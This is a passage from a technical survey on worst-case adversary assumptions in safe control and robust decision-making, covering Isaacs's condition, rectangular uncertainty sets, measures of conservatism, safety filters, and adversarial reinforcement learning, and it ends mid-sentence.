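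Safety games over time usually let the adversary follow a *non-anticipative strategy*, a rule that maps the controller's whole input signal to a disturbance signal. If two input signals are the same up to time *t*, the rule must produce the same disturbance for both up to time *t*. As Paudel and Borquez put it, the disturbance may react to the control applied so far but cannot anticipate future control. "So far" includes the present instant, so the adversary still has the advantage of moving second.

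The restriction on foresight can greatly weaken the adversary. Suppose that gusts and steering can each move a car left or right at 1 metre per second. Ten times a second, the driver chooses a steering direction, and then the adversary chooses the gust's direction. If both push the same way at first, the car moves 0.2 metres from the middle of the lane. The driver then steers back toward the middle, and the adversary can at best cancel that, so the car never gets farther away than 0.2 metres. If the adversary knew all the future steering, the driver would in effect have to plan the whole drive in advance, without reacting to the gusts. Whatever the plan, a steady push to one side or the other would move the car at least 1 metre from the middle for every second of driving.

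With steps of a tenth of a second, being able to reply gains the adversary 0.2 metres, because a driver who saw each gust first would cancel it completely. The gain would be 2 metres with one-second steps and zero in continuous time. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MAGICS* that the discrete Isaacs equation gives the disturbance this momentary advantage and therefore computes the lower value. They trained a controller for a four-legged robot on that basis, although a learned adversary may not do everything the equation allows.

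The advantage disappears in continuous time if the system satisfies *Isaacs's condition*. For every state *x* and every vector *p* that could be a gradient of the value function,

max over *u* of min over *d* of *p*·*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) = min over *d* of max over *u* of *p*·*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*).

The condition always holds when the inputs enter additively, so that *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) = *g*(*x*, *u*) + *h*(*x*, *d*). (This *g* is a part of the dynamics, not the margin function.) The rate *p*·*f* is then a sum in which one term depends on *u* and the other on *d*. The controller makes its term as large as it can, the adversary makes its own as small as it can, and neither gains anything from seeing what the other did. Both sides of the equation equal

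max over *u* of *p*·*g*(*x*, *u*) + min over *d* of *p*·*h*(*x*, *d*).

The braking car has this form, since its speed changes at a rate of −*u* + *d*. Fisac and colleagues assumed the same form for their quadrotor and noted that the solution would not change if the controller replied to the disturbance instead of the disturbance replying to the controller.

The payoff (*u* − *d*)² fails Isaacs's condition because it equals 2 − 2*ud* when *u* and *d* are each −1 or 1. The two inputs multiply, so the best *u* depends on *d*. Inputs can also multiply without violating the condition. Road grip multiplies the force of the brakes, but low grip is the worst case for any amount of braking and full braking is the best response to any grip, so the order of moves again makes no difference. A designer should therefore check the condition before worrying that the adversary is too well informed, because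 if it holds, letting the adversary reply does not weaken the guarantee.

### Whether it can change course

Suppose a drone has to fly to a village and back on a limited battery. Wind that helps it on the way out hinders it on the way back. It completes the outward leg with probability *p* and the return leg with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* depends on the wind and lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the wind stays the same all day, the probability of a complete round trip is *p*(1 − *p*), which has a minimum of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at either end of the range. An adversary that can choose *p* afresh for each leg sets it to 0.2 on the way out and 0.8 on the way back, so each leg succeeds with probability 0.2 and the round trip with probability 0.04. An operator who requires at least a 10 percent chance of success would therefore fly only if the wind is assumed to stay the same for both legs.

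The range of *p* is the same in both cases. What differs is whether the adversary has to stand by its choice, and the standard model for studying this is the *robust Markov decision process*. It replaces the single set of transition probabilities in an ordinary Markov decision process with an *uncertainty set*, a collection of models that the designer considers possible. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the problem as finding

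max over π of min over *P* in 𝒫 of E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)],

where π is the policy, 𝒫 the uncertainty set and *P* the model that determines how the state moves. In this basic version the adversary, often called Nature, picks one model before the first step and keeps it. The controller may adapt its actions to what it observes along the way, so the two sides have unequal freedom.

An uncertainty set is *s-rectangular* if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities out of each state independently of those out of every other state. It is *sa-rectangular* if the choice is also independent for each action within a state. The name comes from rectangles, which contain every combination of horizontal and vertical coordinates within their limits. Under Grand-Clément's test for s-rectangularity, no unknown parameter may appear in the transitions out of two different states. The drone with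 a steady wind fails this test because *p* governs both legs. The smallest rectangular set that contains the drone's models gives each leg its own *p*, and the worst case in that set is 0.04.

The two kinds of rectangularity differ in what the adversary knows. Grand-Clément repeatedly uses an example that amounts to a robot having to get through one of two doors. The left door is open with probability *p* and the right door with probability 1 − *p*. When *p* is 0 or 1, exactly one door is open. Under s-rectangularity, one *p* applies to both doors, so a robot that tosses a coin gets through half the time whichever door is open. Under sa-rectangularity, the adversary has a separate *p* for each action and can shut both doors, so the robot never gets through. The result is the same as if the adversary saw which door the robot picked and then closed it.

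The doors also show that a controller can learn from an adversary whose choice is fixed. If the same door stays open for ten trips, the robot guesses on the first trip and then knows which door to use, so it averages 9.5 successes. If the adversary can switch doors before each trip, the robot learns nothing useful from past trips and averages 5. If the adversary can also wait until the robot has picked a door, the robot never succeeds. Even an adversary with a fixed choice can prevent learning if it may also set *p* to one half. Chance then decides anew on each trip which door is open, and the robot again averages 5.

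Grand-Clément proves the general version of this. An adversary that can change the model at every step, after seeing the state, has exactly as much power as the smallest s-rectangular set allows. If it also sees the action first, it has as much power as the smallest sa-rectangular set allows. In both cases, there is an optimal policy that doesn't depend on the past. Assuming such an adversary therefore rules out any benefit from learning about the environment during operation, which is an odd assumption for a robot that is mainly uncertain about the weight of the day's cargo.

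### Why dynamic programming gives the adversary this freedom

Designers accept rectangular sets mainly because they can compute with them. *Dynamic programming* solves a problem of many steps by working backward, one state at a time, as the Isaacs equation does. For an sa-rectangular set, the value of a state satisfies

*v*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *P*(·|*s*, *a*) of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′) },

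where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. For an s-rectangular set, the controller picks a probability for each action, and the adversary then picks the transitions for all the actions together.

In the drone example, this calculation loses the link between the two legs. It works backward, starting with the return leg, where the worst wind leaves a success probability of 0.2. It stores that number and moves to the outward leg, where the worst wind reduces the probability to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Because the calculation doesn't store the fact that the first 0.2 came from *p* = 0.8, it can use *p* = 0.2 on the outward leg. To keep the wind fixed, it would have to store a result for every possible *p* and take the minimum only at the end, which is easy with one unknown number but quickly becomes impossible as the number of unknowns grows into the hundreds.

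Grand-Clément shows that no cleverer choice of set avoids the problem. For a closed uncertainty set, the equation for s-rectangular sets gives the right answer for every reward, starting point and discount factor exactly when the set is s-rectangular once all mixtures of its members have been added. A closely related theorem is that, among closed sets that already contain all their mixtures, only the s-rectangular ones guarantee a policy that is best wherever the system starts, for every reward and discount factor. For other sets, the best action in a state may depend on where the system might have started, which is awkward for a safety filter that has to store one fallback action per state.

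Without rectangularity, even computing the worst case for a given policy can be extremely hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a traveller on a network of one-way roads can visit every town exactly once and return home. The state is the traveller's current town, and the adversary chooses the probability of taking each road. The traveller collects a reward of 1 whenever they are at home, so the adversary wants to keep them away for as long as possible. The adversary's choices in different towns are linked by the constraint that the probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1. Under this constraint, the average time between visits home cannot exceed the number of towns. The adversary can push the reward down to its theoretical minimum only by sending the traveller on a tour of every town, if such a tour exists. A method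 for computing the worst case exactly would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only as a power of its size. The controller in this proof has no choices to make, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding the adversary's best move.

A rectangular adversary, by contrast, faces an ordinary decision problem. Once the controller's policy is fixed, the adversary's "actions" in each state are the transition probabilities it may choose there, and the usual methods find its best choice. This links robust decision processes to *stochastic games*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In a stochastic game, two players act in every state, and their choices together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. An sa-rectangular problem corresponds to a game in which the adversary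 moves after the controller, and an s-rectangular problem to one in which they move at the same time. Grand-Clément writes that Satia and Lave noticed the connection in 1973, in the first paper on robust decision processes.

The connection lets researchers apply decades of results about games to robust problems. However, players in a stochastic game can see and respond to each other's past moves, while Nature in the basic robust problem chooses once. This difference doesn't matter for discounted rewards and the usual rectangular sets, because both sides have best strategies that depend only on the current state. For long-run average rewards, a player in a stochastic game may need to use the whole history, so the results do not carry over automatically.

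In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, as in the sa-rectangular model, the adversary picks the worst disturbance independently for every state and control. Reachability therefore treats an unknown constant, such as the weight of cargo, as if it could change at any instant. This doesn't make the guarantee for the braking car more conservative, because the car's worst disturbance is constant anyway. For systems like the drone, where the same value cannot be bad at every stage, it can make the guarantee much more conservative. A designer can hold the unknown constant by adding it to the state variables, but that uses up one of the six or seven dimensions a grid can handle, and the resulting controller needs the constant's value as an input.

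### Between one fixed model and a free choice everywhere

Some uncertainty sets give the adversary more freedom than a single fixed parameter but less than a rectangular set. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) motivate such sets in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* with a picture of a circle inside a square. The centre is the designer's best estimate, and each axis measures the error in one parameter. At the corners of the square, every parameter is as wrong as it can be at the same time, which is unlikely if the errors have separate causes. The circle excludes those corners. In higher dimensions, the corners take up nearly all the space. A square has 1.3 times the area of the circle inside it, but a ten-dimensional cube has about 400 times the volume of the sphere inside it.

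Volume exaggerates the added pessimism, however, because only the worst point in the set matters. Suppose each of ten errors lowers performance by the same small amount per unit. If every error can reach 1, the worst corner of the cube lowers performance by 10 times that amount, while the worst point of the sphere lowers it by √10 times, or about 3.2. A rectangular set is then about three times as pessimistic as a sphere with ten parameters, and ten times as pessimistic with a hundred. That is still a considerable difference for a designer deciding whether a system is safe enough to run.

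Another way to rule out the corners, known as "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many times the model may depart from the best estimate. If the best estimate for the drone is a success probability of 0.5 on each leg, and the adversary may lower only one leg to 0.2, the round trip succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Dynamic programming can handle this limit if the state includes a count of the adversary's remaining departures. On the return leg, the stored value is 0.2 if the adversary still has its one departure and 0.5 if it does not. The count makes the state space larger. The designer also has to justify the limit, because repeated departures are often possible when they share a cause, such as a storm that affects every leg of a journey.

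It is less clear whether a computer can find the worst case in a spherical set. Kumar and colleagues argue that the general hardness proof they consider does not apply to such sets, because it relies on uncertainty sets with many separate linear constraints, whereas a sphere has only one limit on the total error. They also show that a sphere is a union of infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total error among the state-action pairs. The adversary first divides the total error and then plays an ordinary rectangular game. In experiments, their algorithm based on this idea did much better than brute-force search. But the problem could still be hard even though one hardness proof does not apply, and they call these sets only "potentially tractable".

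### What it is trying to achieve

The least realistic assumption is that the adversary wants only failure. Weather has no aims. Most people who share a road or an airspace with a machine want to get somewhere safely, and even a thief is usually more interested in taking the cargo than in causing a crash. The drone example shows how much the aim matters, and that its effect depends on the freedom to change course. The table gives the probability of a round trip when an adversary sets the wind, when *p* is drawn uniformly from 0.2 to 0.8, and when a helper sets the wind.

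| | Adversary | Chance | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same *p* on both legs | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| New *p* on each leg | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Changing wind greatly reduces the drone's chance of success only if an adversary controls it. When the wind is random, drawing it again for the return leg slightly raises the chance of success, from 0.22 to 0.25, because a bad wind on one leg no longer has to be repeated on the other. A designer who allows for changing wind is right that real winds change, but may still be far too pessimistic in assuming that they change in whatever way most harms the drone.

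Assuming strict opposition still has a great advantage, because the designer does not have to know what other drivers want. A system that withstands the opponent's best play also withstands anything milder, so the guarantee holds whatever the motive behind the disturbance.

Assuming that other drivers want to avoid a crash is not enough to guarantee safety. In the example of the car passing another vehicle, suppose that both drivers want as much clearance as possible. There are two good outcomes. The car can pass on the left while the other vehicle swerves right, which leaves 2 metres, or pass on the right while it swerves left, which leaves 4. Neither driver could do better by changing sides alone. But if the car's driver expects the first outcome and the other driver expects the second, both go left and collide, even though each acted sensibly on what they expected. A guarantee that relies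 on the aims of others must therefore also cover their expectations, which a designer usually knows even less about.

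## What conservatism means and how it is measured

A designer who gives the adversary too much power still gets a valid guarantee, but it is conservative because the system gives something up to guard against disturbances that never occur. Engineers use "conservative" for three different losses, and a design can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three losses and their causes

Suppose the designer of the braking car allowed for a disturbance of up to 4 metres per second squared, but the road is always dry and level and the air is still. From 20 metres per second, the certified stopping distance is 50 metres and the actual distance is 25 metres.

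One loss consists of safe states that the certificate excludes. At 20 metres per second, these are the states between 25 and 50 metres from the wall. The loss can be measured as the excluded share of the true safe set, but this share depends on how far from the wall the count extends. For speeds up to 20 metres per second, it is 9 percent if the count extends to 100 metres and 20 percent if it extends to only 50 metres.

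Conservatism can also reduce nominal performance, which is how well the system does when no adversary is acting. A car that follows the edge of the certified safe set slows at 4 metres per second squared and takes 5 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. A car that keeps its speed until 25 metres remain and then brakes fully takes 3.75 seconds, so the guarantee adds 1.25 seconds to each stop. Excluding states doesn't always slow the system. Excluding a corner that a warehouse robot never visits doesn't affect its work, but excluding a doorway may prevent it from doing its job.

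A safety filter can also override commands that would have done no harm. The car's filter never overrides a driver who starts braking 60 metres from the wall, but on every stop it overrides a driver who brakes fully at 30 metres. The number of needless overrides therefore depends on who is driving. Counting them also requires knowing what would have happened without the filter, which usually means replaying the drive in a simulator. A language model's refusal of a harmless request is the same kind of loss.

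The remedy for these losses depends on their cause. If the assumed adversary is stronger than anything the system will meet, the designer should weaken it. If the assumed adversary is realistic but the computed solution to the game is only approximate, the designer should improve the approximation, not weaken the adversary. If the filter intervenes earlier than necessary, the designer can change when it intervenes without changing the safe set.

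### Noise instead of an opponent

The conservatism added by a too-powerful adversary is easiest to see when the real disturbance is random. Suppose the disturbance on the braking car is drawn independently every 0.1 seconds from a uniform distribution between −4 and 4 metres per second squared. Without the disturbance, the car stops in 2.5 seconds, or 25 intervals. A disturbance *d*ᵢ in one interval changes the speed by 0.1*d*ᵢ for the rest of the stop. If *r*ᵢ seconds remain, this moves the stopping point by about 0.1*d*ᵢ*r*ᵢ metres.

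A uniform variable between −4 and 4 has a variance of 8²/12, or about 5.33. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the stopping distance is about

5.33 × 0.1² × Σ *r*ᵢ² ≈ 5.33 × 0.01 × 52 ≈ 2.8.

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 1.7 metres, so three standard deviations are about 5 metres. A car that starts braking 30 metres from the wall would fail to stop in time only a few times in a thousand. The worst case adds 25 metres to the nominal 25, five times the 5-metre margin.

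Most of this saving depends on the disturbance in each interval being independent of the one before, so that pushes that speed the car up and pushes that slow it down mostly cancel over 25 intervals. If the disturbance instead takes one random value from the same uniform range at the start of each stop and keeps it, as a steady slope would, the car needs 200/(8 − *d*) metres to stop. That is more than 30 metres whenever *d* exceeds 1.33, which happens on one stop in three. To reduce failures to three in a thousand, the driver would have to brake 49.7 metres from the wall, which is almost the worst-case distance.

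A histogram of individual measurements would look the same in both cases, so an engineer has to check how long disturbances last to tell them apart. Between the two extremes, the spread grows roughly with the square root of how long each value lasts, so holding each value for 0.4 seconds instead of 0.1 doubles the spread. Slopes and headwinds often last for an entire stop. Some filters update their estimates of the disturbance while the system runs, but a designer who simply replaces the worst case with three standard deviations is assuming that disturbances are independent from moment to moment.

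### The price of robustness

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, gave designers a way to choose a point between the nominal case and the worst case. They studied optimisation problems with linear constraints of the form Σ *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *b*, where the designer chooses the *x*ⱼ but knows each coefficient *a*ⱼ only to within ±*δ*ⱼ of an estimate *ā*ⱼ. An older method required the constraint to hold with every coefficient at its worst value. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the adversary push at most Γ of the *n* coefficients to their worst values. The constraint becomes

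Σ *ā*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of *δ*ⱼ|*x*ⱼ|) ≤ *b*.

The budget of uncertainty, Γ, is the number of coefficients the adversary can push to their worst values. If Γ is not a whole number, the adversary can also push one more coefficient part of the way. With Γ = 0 the designer trusts the estimates, and with Γ = *n*, the total number of uncertain coefficients, the designer plans for the full worst case. The "lightning does not strike twice" limit on departures from a best-estimate model works on the same principle.

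Protecting against this model's fictitious adversary also limits the probability of violating the constraint when the errors are random. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, this probability is at most exp(−Γ²/(2*n*)), where Γ is the budget and *n* is the number of uncertain coefficients, however the errors are distributed within their ranges. A budget of a few times √*n* therefore makes a violation unlikely, and is much less than *n* when there are many coefficients.

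Bertsimas and Sim's numerical example is a knapsack that can carry a weight of 4,000. The designer has to pick the most valuable load from 200 items, and each item's weight may differ from its estimate by up to 10 percent. The probabilities in the table come from a sharper bound that they also derive.

| Budget Γ | Bound on the probability of overload | Value of the best load | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
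| 0 | none | 5,592 | 0 |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 82 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

The last column shows the price of robustness, which is the nominal performance lost. Allowing for 37 bad weights out of 200 reduces performance by less than a third as much as allowing for all of them. Even complete protection reduces it only slightly here, because a 10 percent error in the weights is small. The braking car loses far more performance because its worst disturbance cancels half of its braking.

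Most of the gain again depends on the errors being independent. If one faulty scale weighed every item, all the weights would be wrong by the same percentage, anywhere from −10 to 10. The load chosen with Γ = 36.8 would then be too heavy more than a third of the time, instead of less than 1% of the time.

### Approximations that err on the safe side

A designer who can't solve the right game exactly can still keep the guarantee by ensuring that every error shrinks the safe set. Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024), in *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, do this for systems too large to solve on a grid. The Hopf formula can solve games with thousands of state variables, but only if the dynamics are linear. They therefore replace the real system with a linear model, bound the difference between the two, and treat that difference as an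 extra disturbance controlled by the adversary. They applied the method to a five-vehicle pursuit game with fifteen state variables, about twice as many as a grid can handle.

A disturbance added to represent modelling error uses up control as a real one would. If a simplified model of the car's brakes could be wrong by 1 metre per second squared, the certified stopping distance would rise from 50 metres to 200/(8 − 4 − 1), or about 67 metres. A tighter bound on the modelling error would reduce the extra 17 metres, but better weather data would not. Sharpless and colleagues tighten their bound by considering only states from which some combination of inputs could reach the target in the available time.

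Losses of this kind can themselves have several causes. Bajelani, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Direct Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Safe Set Computation under Measurement Noise*, separate them for a method that computes a safe set directly from recordings, without any equations for the system. Each recording consists of a state, a control and the rate at which the state was changing. To find out what the same control would do at a new state *x*, the method takes the recorded rate and allows for an error of up to

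*L*|*x* − *x*ₘ| + 2*D* + ε.

Here *x*ₘ is the recorded state, *L* limits how much the dynamics can differ between nearby states, *D* is the disturbance bound and ε covers measurement noise. The method assumes the worst error for every recording, then uses the recording that gives the best result under that assumption. This can underestimate what the controller can do but never overestimates it, so the computed safe set always lies inside the true one.

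The term with *L* comes from sparse data and shrinks as recordings fill the state space. The noise term doesn't shrink with more recordings, and only better sensors reduce it. The disturbance term seems permanent too. It has a factor of 2 because the disturbance may have helped as much as possible during the recording and may do as much harm as possible later.

But the disturbance term can vanish, as the braking car shows. In recordings of full braking, the car slows at 4 to 12 metres per second squared, depending on the disturbance. Because the disturbance in each recording is unknown, the method subtracts 2 × 4 = 8 from every measured deceleration. If all the recordings come from a calm day, the measured value is 8, and 8 − 8 = 0 leaves no guaranteed braking. But a recording made in the strongest headwind gives 12, and 12 − 8 = 4 is exactly the true worst case. Bajelani and colleagues proved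 that the loss from disturbances disappears in general if the disturbance simply adds to the dynamics and the data contain, near every state, the best control combined with the most helpful disturbance. In a simulation of a system with only a position and a velocity, 500 noise-free recordings were enough to recover the exact safe set.

Their other test is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, with sensors that may misjudge its position by up to 0.2 metres and its heading by up to 2 degrees. The computed safe set was visibly smaller than the true one, mainly because the method assumes that any allowed sensor error could happen at any time. Replacing the error bounds with probabilities would recover much of the missing part of the safe set, but the guarantee would then be probabilistic too.

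### When the filter steps in

Even with an exact safe set, a designer must decide how close to its edge the filter should let the system come. A filter that checks the state only at intervals needs some buffer, which engineers often choose by trial and error. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) computes the buffer instead. The filter takes over in any state from which the system could become unsafe before the next check, assuming the worst case for both the disturbance and the program it supervises.

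In Borquez's simulations, a small robot drove past four obstacles with a planner that ignored them. When the filter switched at the exact edge of the safe set, 5 to 11 of every 100 runs stayed free of collisions, depending on the time between checks. With the computed buffer, 67 to 86 did. The remaining failures arose because the safe set was still computed as if the fallback policy could change the controls continuously. Runs with longer intervals between checks were safer. Borquez suggests that because the planner ignored the obstacles rather than steering toward them, the larger buffer was more than the delay required and made up for other errors. Some caution that looks needless in a safety filter may be compensating for a flaw elsewhere, and a designer who reduces it could expose that flaw.

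Smoother filters intervene early by design, because they limit how fast the margin may fall. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) sets that limit with a single number *s* between 0 and 1, the largest fraction of the margin that the system may lose in one step. With *s* = 1, the filter acts only when the next step would leave the safe set. With *s* = 0.1, it starts to slow a fast approach to the boundary much earlier. The safe set is the same for both settings, so a measure of excluded states would not distinguish a filter that rarely intervenes from one that does so constantly. The designer can raise *s* if the filter intervenes too often, but a low value still makes sense when the actuators are slow or the measurements are noisy.

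### Strict limits that leave no solution

Sometimes hardly any state is safe, even with a realistic adversary and an accurate computation, because the designer has put too much into the failure set. Many engineering limits are recommendations. Running a battery outside its recommended range for a minute shortens its life a little, but standard reachability treats this the same as a crash.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) distinguishes hard limits, which the system must never break, from soft limits, which it may break for at most *Q* seconds in total. The method adds a state variable that starts at *Q* and counts down whenever the system is outside a soft limit. The controller must reach its target before this budget runs out, whatever the disturbance does. Setting *Q* = 0 gives the standard safe set,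 and increasing *Q* never shrinks the set. However, the added variable takes up one of the few dimensions that a grid can handle.

For example, suppose a vehicle has one second to land from a height of up to 18 metres. Its recommended top speed, a soft limit, is 10 metres per second, and its structural limit is 15. At the recommended speed it can descend at most 10 metres, so no controller can land it from 14 metres without breaking the soft limit.

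Their more realistic example is an airliner that loses its engines shortly before landing and has to glide down in uncertain wind. Its speed must stay between 61 and 83 metres per second, and it would stall below 61. The recommended range is 66 to 78. From heights above about 22 metres, the aircraft can land safely only by leaving the recommended range for a while, so a filter that strictly enforced that range would find no safe action. The designer still has to decide which limits may be exceeded temporarily and for how many seconds, because those choices can't be derived mathematically.

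### The frozen robot

A robot crossing a busy room can also run out of acceptable actions. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. They argued that uncertainty about where each person will go contributes little to the problem. If people fill a corridor side by side and walk toward the robot, even a perfect forecast of their present paths would show no gap, because the gap opens only when they make room for the robot. Trautman (2013) notes in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a passable path typically exists even though the planner finds none.

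Assuming a worst-case opponent makes the problem much worse. Someone who can walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction could, after two seconds, be anywhere within 3 metres of where they started, an area of 28 square metres. With a handful of such people, no part of an ordinary room could be certified as free.

Whether standing still is safe depends on the failure set. A hostile pedestrian who is faster than the robot can bump into it whether it moves or not, so if every contact counts as failure, stopping is no safer than driving on. To certify stopping as safe, the designer must count only collisions that happen while the robot is moving. That may be reasonable in a cafeteria, where walking into a stationary robot usually does little harm. But a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the people behind it, and the gliding airliner can't stop at all. A robot that never moves would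 also get a perfect score if only the collisions it causes were counted.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the opposite assumption, that people cooperate. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to cross six metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. One planner predicted people's paths jointly with the robot's own, assuming that everyone tries to avoid collisions. At densities near one person per square metre, it did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler one that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

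The planner that ignored cooperation treated people as independent of the robot rather than hostile to it, so the experiment didn't test a worst-case design. It does show that leaving out cooperation can make a robot less safe as well as slower. Trautman (2017) observes in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* that planners that model people and the robot separately tend to be either overcautious or overaggressive.

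Cooperation also requires people to notice the robot. The first version in the cafeteria, a low platform with a camera and a laptop, was nearly invisible to diners once there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers made it about the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and people responded well. A planner that counted on cooperation would have been relying on people who had not seen the earlier robot.

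## Training a controller against a learned opponent

A simulated two-legged robot can have 17 state variables, about ten more than a grid can handle. For systems with this many variables, researchers often let both players learn by trial and error instead of solving the Isaacs equation. The adversary's strength then depends on the quality of its training as well as the disturbance bound, so a controller can look robust merely because its opponent is weak.

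### Two policies with opposite rewards

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya proposed such training in 2005, taking the idea of nature as an opponent from H-infinity control. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues extended it to neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which gave the method its current name, often shortened to RARL. They reasoned that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts as a force on the robot's feet that opposes their motion. A controller that has learned to withstand such forces should therefore cope with the unexpected friction.

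The controller and the adversary are two neural networks that both observe the state *s*. The controller outputs an action *a*, such as the torques of the robot's motors, and the adversary outputs a disturbance *d*, a set of forces on chosen points of the robot's body. The simulator works out the next state and a reward *r*, for example for moving forward. The controller receives *r* and the adversary −*r*, so the aim is to find

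max over π of min over ν of E[Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *d*ₜ)],

where π is the controller's policy and ν the adversary's. Training alternates between them:

1. Start with random parameters for both policies.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run the simulation many times, and shift the controller toward actions that brought more reward.
3. Hold the controller fixed and improve the adversary in the same way.
4. Go back to step 2, until neither policy changes much.

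The designer chooses where the adversary may push and how hard. If the maximum force is zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. The adversary can choose a new force at every time step, so it has roughly as much freedom as it would under a rectangular uncertainty set.

Trained adversaries can find attacks that are not obvious. In one task, the controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to go even faster to stay under the pole, and could run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

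### The original results and later tests

Pinto and colleagues compared their method with the same learning algorithm without an adversary. They trained 50 controllers per task from different random starting points. The table shows the average reward of the best controller from each method when no adversary was present.

| Task | Where the adversary pushed | Ordinary training | Training with an adversary |
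|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Two-legged walker | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Training against an adversary made the best running and walking controllers 7 to 8 percent better even when they were tested without one. Ordinary training had therefore not found the best policy for undisturbed conditions. The adversary evidently helped the search, perhaps by forcing the controller to practise difficult situations. Controllers trained with an adversary also kept more of their reward when the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction of the floor, or trained a new adversary against the finished controller.

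Later tests were less favourable. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained the hopper against one adversary and tested it over a range of masses and frictions. Its average reward was 1,094, compared with 1,182 for a hopper trained without an adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that their results differ from those of Pinto and colleagues because their own adversary altered the motor commands, whereas Pinto and colleagues had applied forces to hand-picked points on the body.

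Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. They froze each finished controller and trained a new adversary against it. On a running task with a two-legged walker, the original method scored 258, three of its successors scored between 229 and 254, and the new method scored 300. The original and new methods each had only five training runs, with a standard deviation of about 50, so the gap between them is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. A controller trained without an adversary scored 261, but it was also tested without one, so the comparison doesn't show how much robustness adversarial training added.

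Engineers still use the original alternating scheme. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to small unmanned aircraft. But much of the recent research is on fixing the training process, which can fail in several ways.

### Why taking turns may not lead to an equilibrium

The example of a car passing another vehicle shows the simplest failure. If the car passes on the left, the adversary's best reply is to swerve left. The car then switches to the right, the adversary follows, and the car goes back to the left. If each player keeps making the best reply to the other's last move, they cycle forever and never reach the game's equilibrium, which requires both to randomise.

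Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that taking turns can also make a system unstable. They studied the standard test case of robust control, in which the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. In their one-variable example, with one sign reversed for readability, each time step multiplies the state *x* by

2.7 − 0.45*k* + 0.15*ℓ*.

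Here *k* is the strength of the controller's response to *x*, and *ℓ* is the strength of the adversary's. The state shrinks toward zero, as it should, if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The players compete over a cost instead of a reward, so the controller minimises and the adversary maximises. Each step adds

(1 + *k*² − 2.07*ℓ*²)*x*²

to the cost. The first two terms charge the controller for being away from zero and for its effort, and the last charges the adversary for its own effort. At the equilibrium, *k* is about 5.5 and *ℓ* about 0.88.

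Suppose training starts with *k* = 4.6. Without an adversary, the multiplier is 0.63, so the controller seems adequate. But when the adversary trains against it, *ℓ* rises to about 2.5, where the multiplier reaches 1 and the state stops shrinking. Each step near that point still adds about 9.5*x*² to the cost, so the adversary can make the total arbitrarily large.

Starting at *k* = 6.6, the system stays stable in the first round, because the adversary's best reply is *ℓ* = −2.56 and the multiplier is then −0.65. The controller then trains against that fixed reply, with a cost per step of about (*k*² − 12.6)*x*², which is negative when *k* is below 3.5. In that range, the controller can reduce its total cost by letting the state grow, because a larger state increases the penalty on the adversary's effort. It lowers *k* to about 2.9, where the multiplier reaches 1 and the system again becomes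 unstable.

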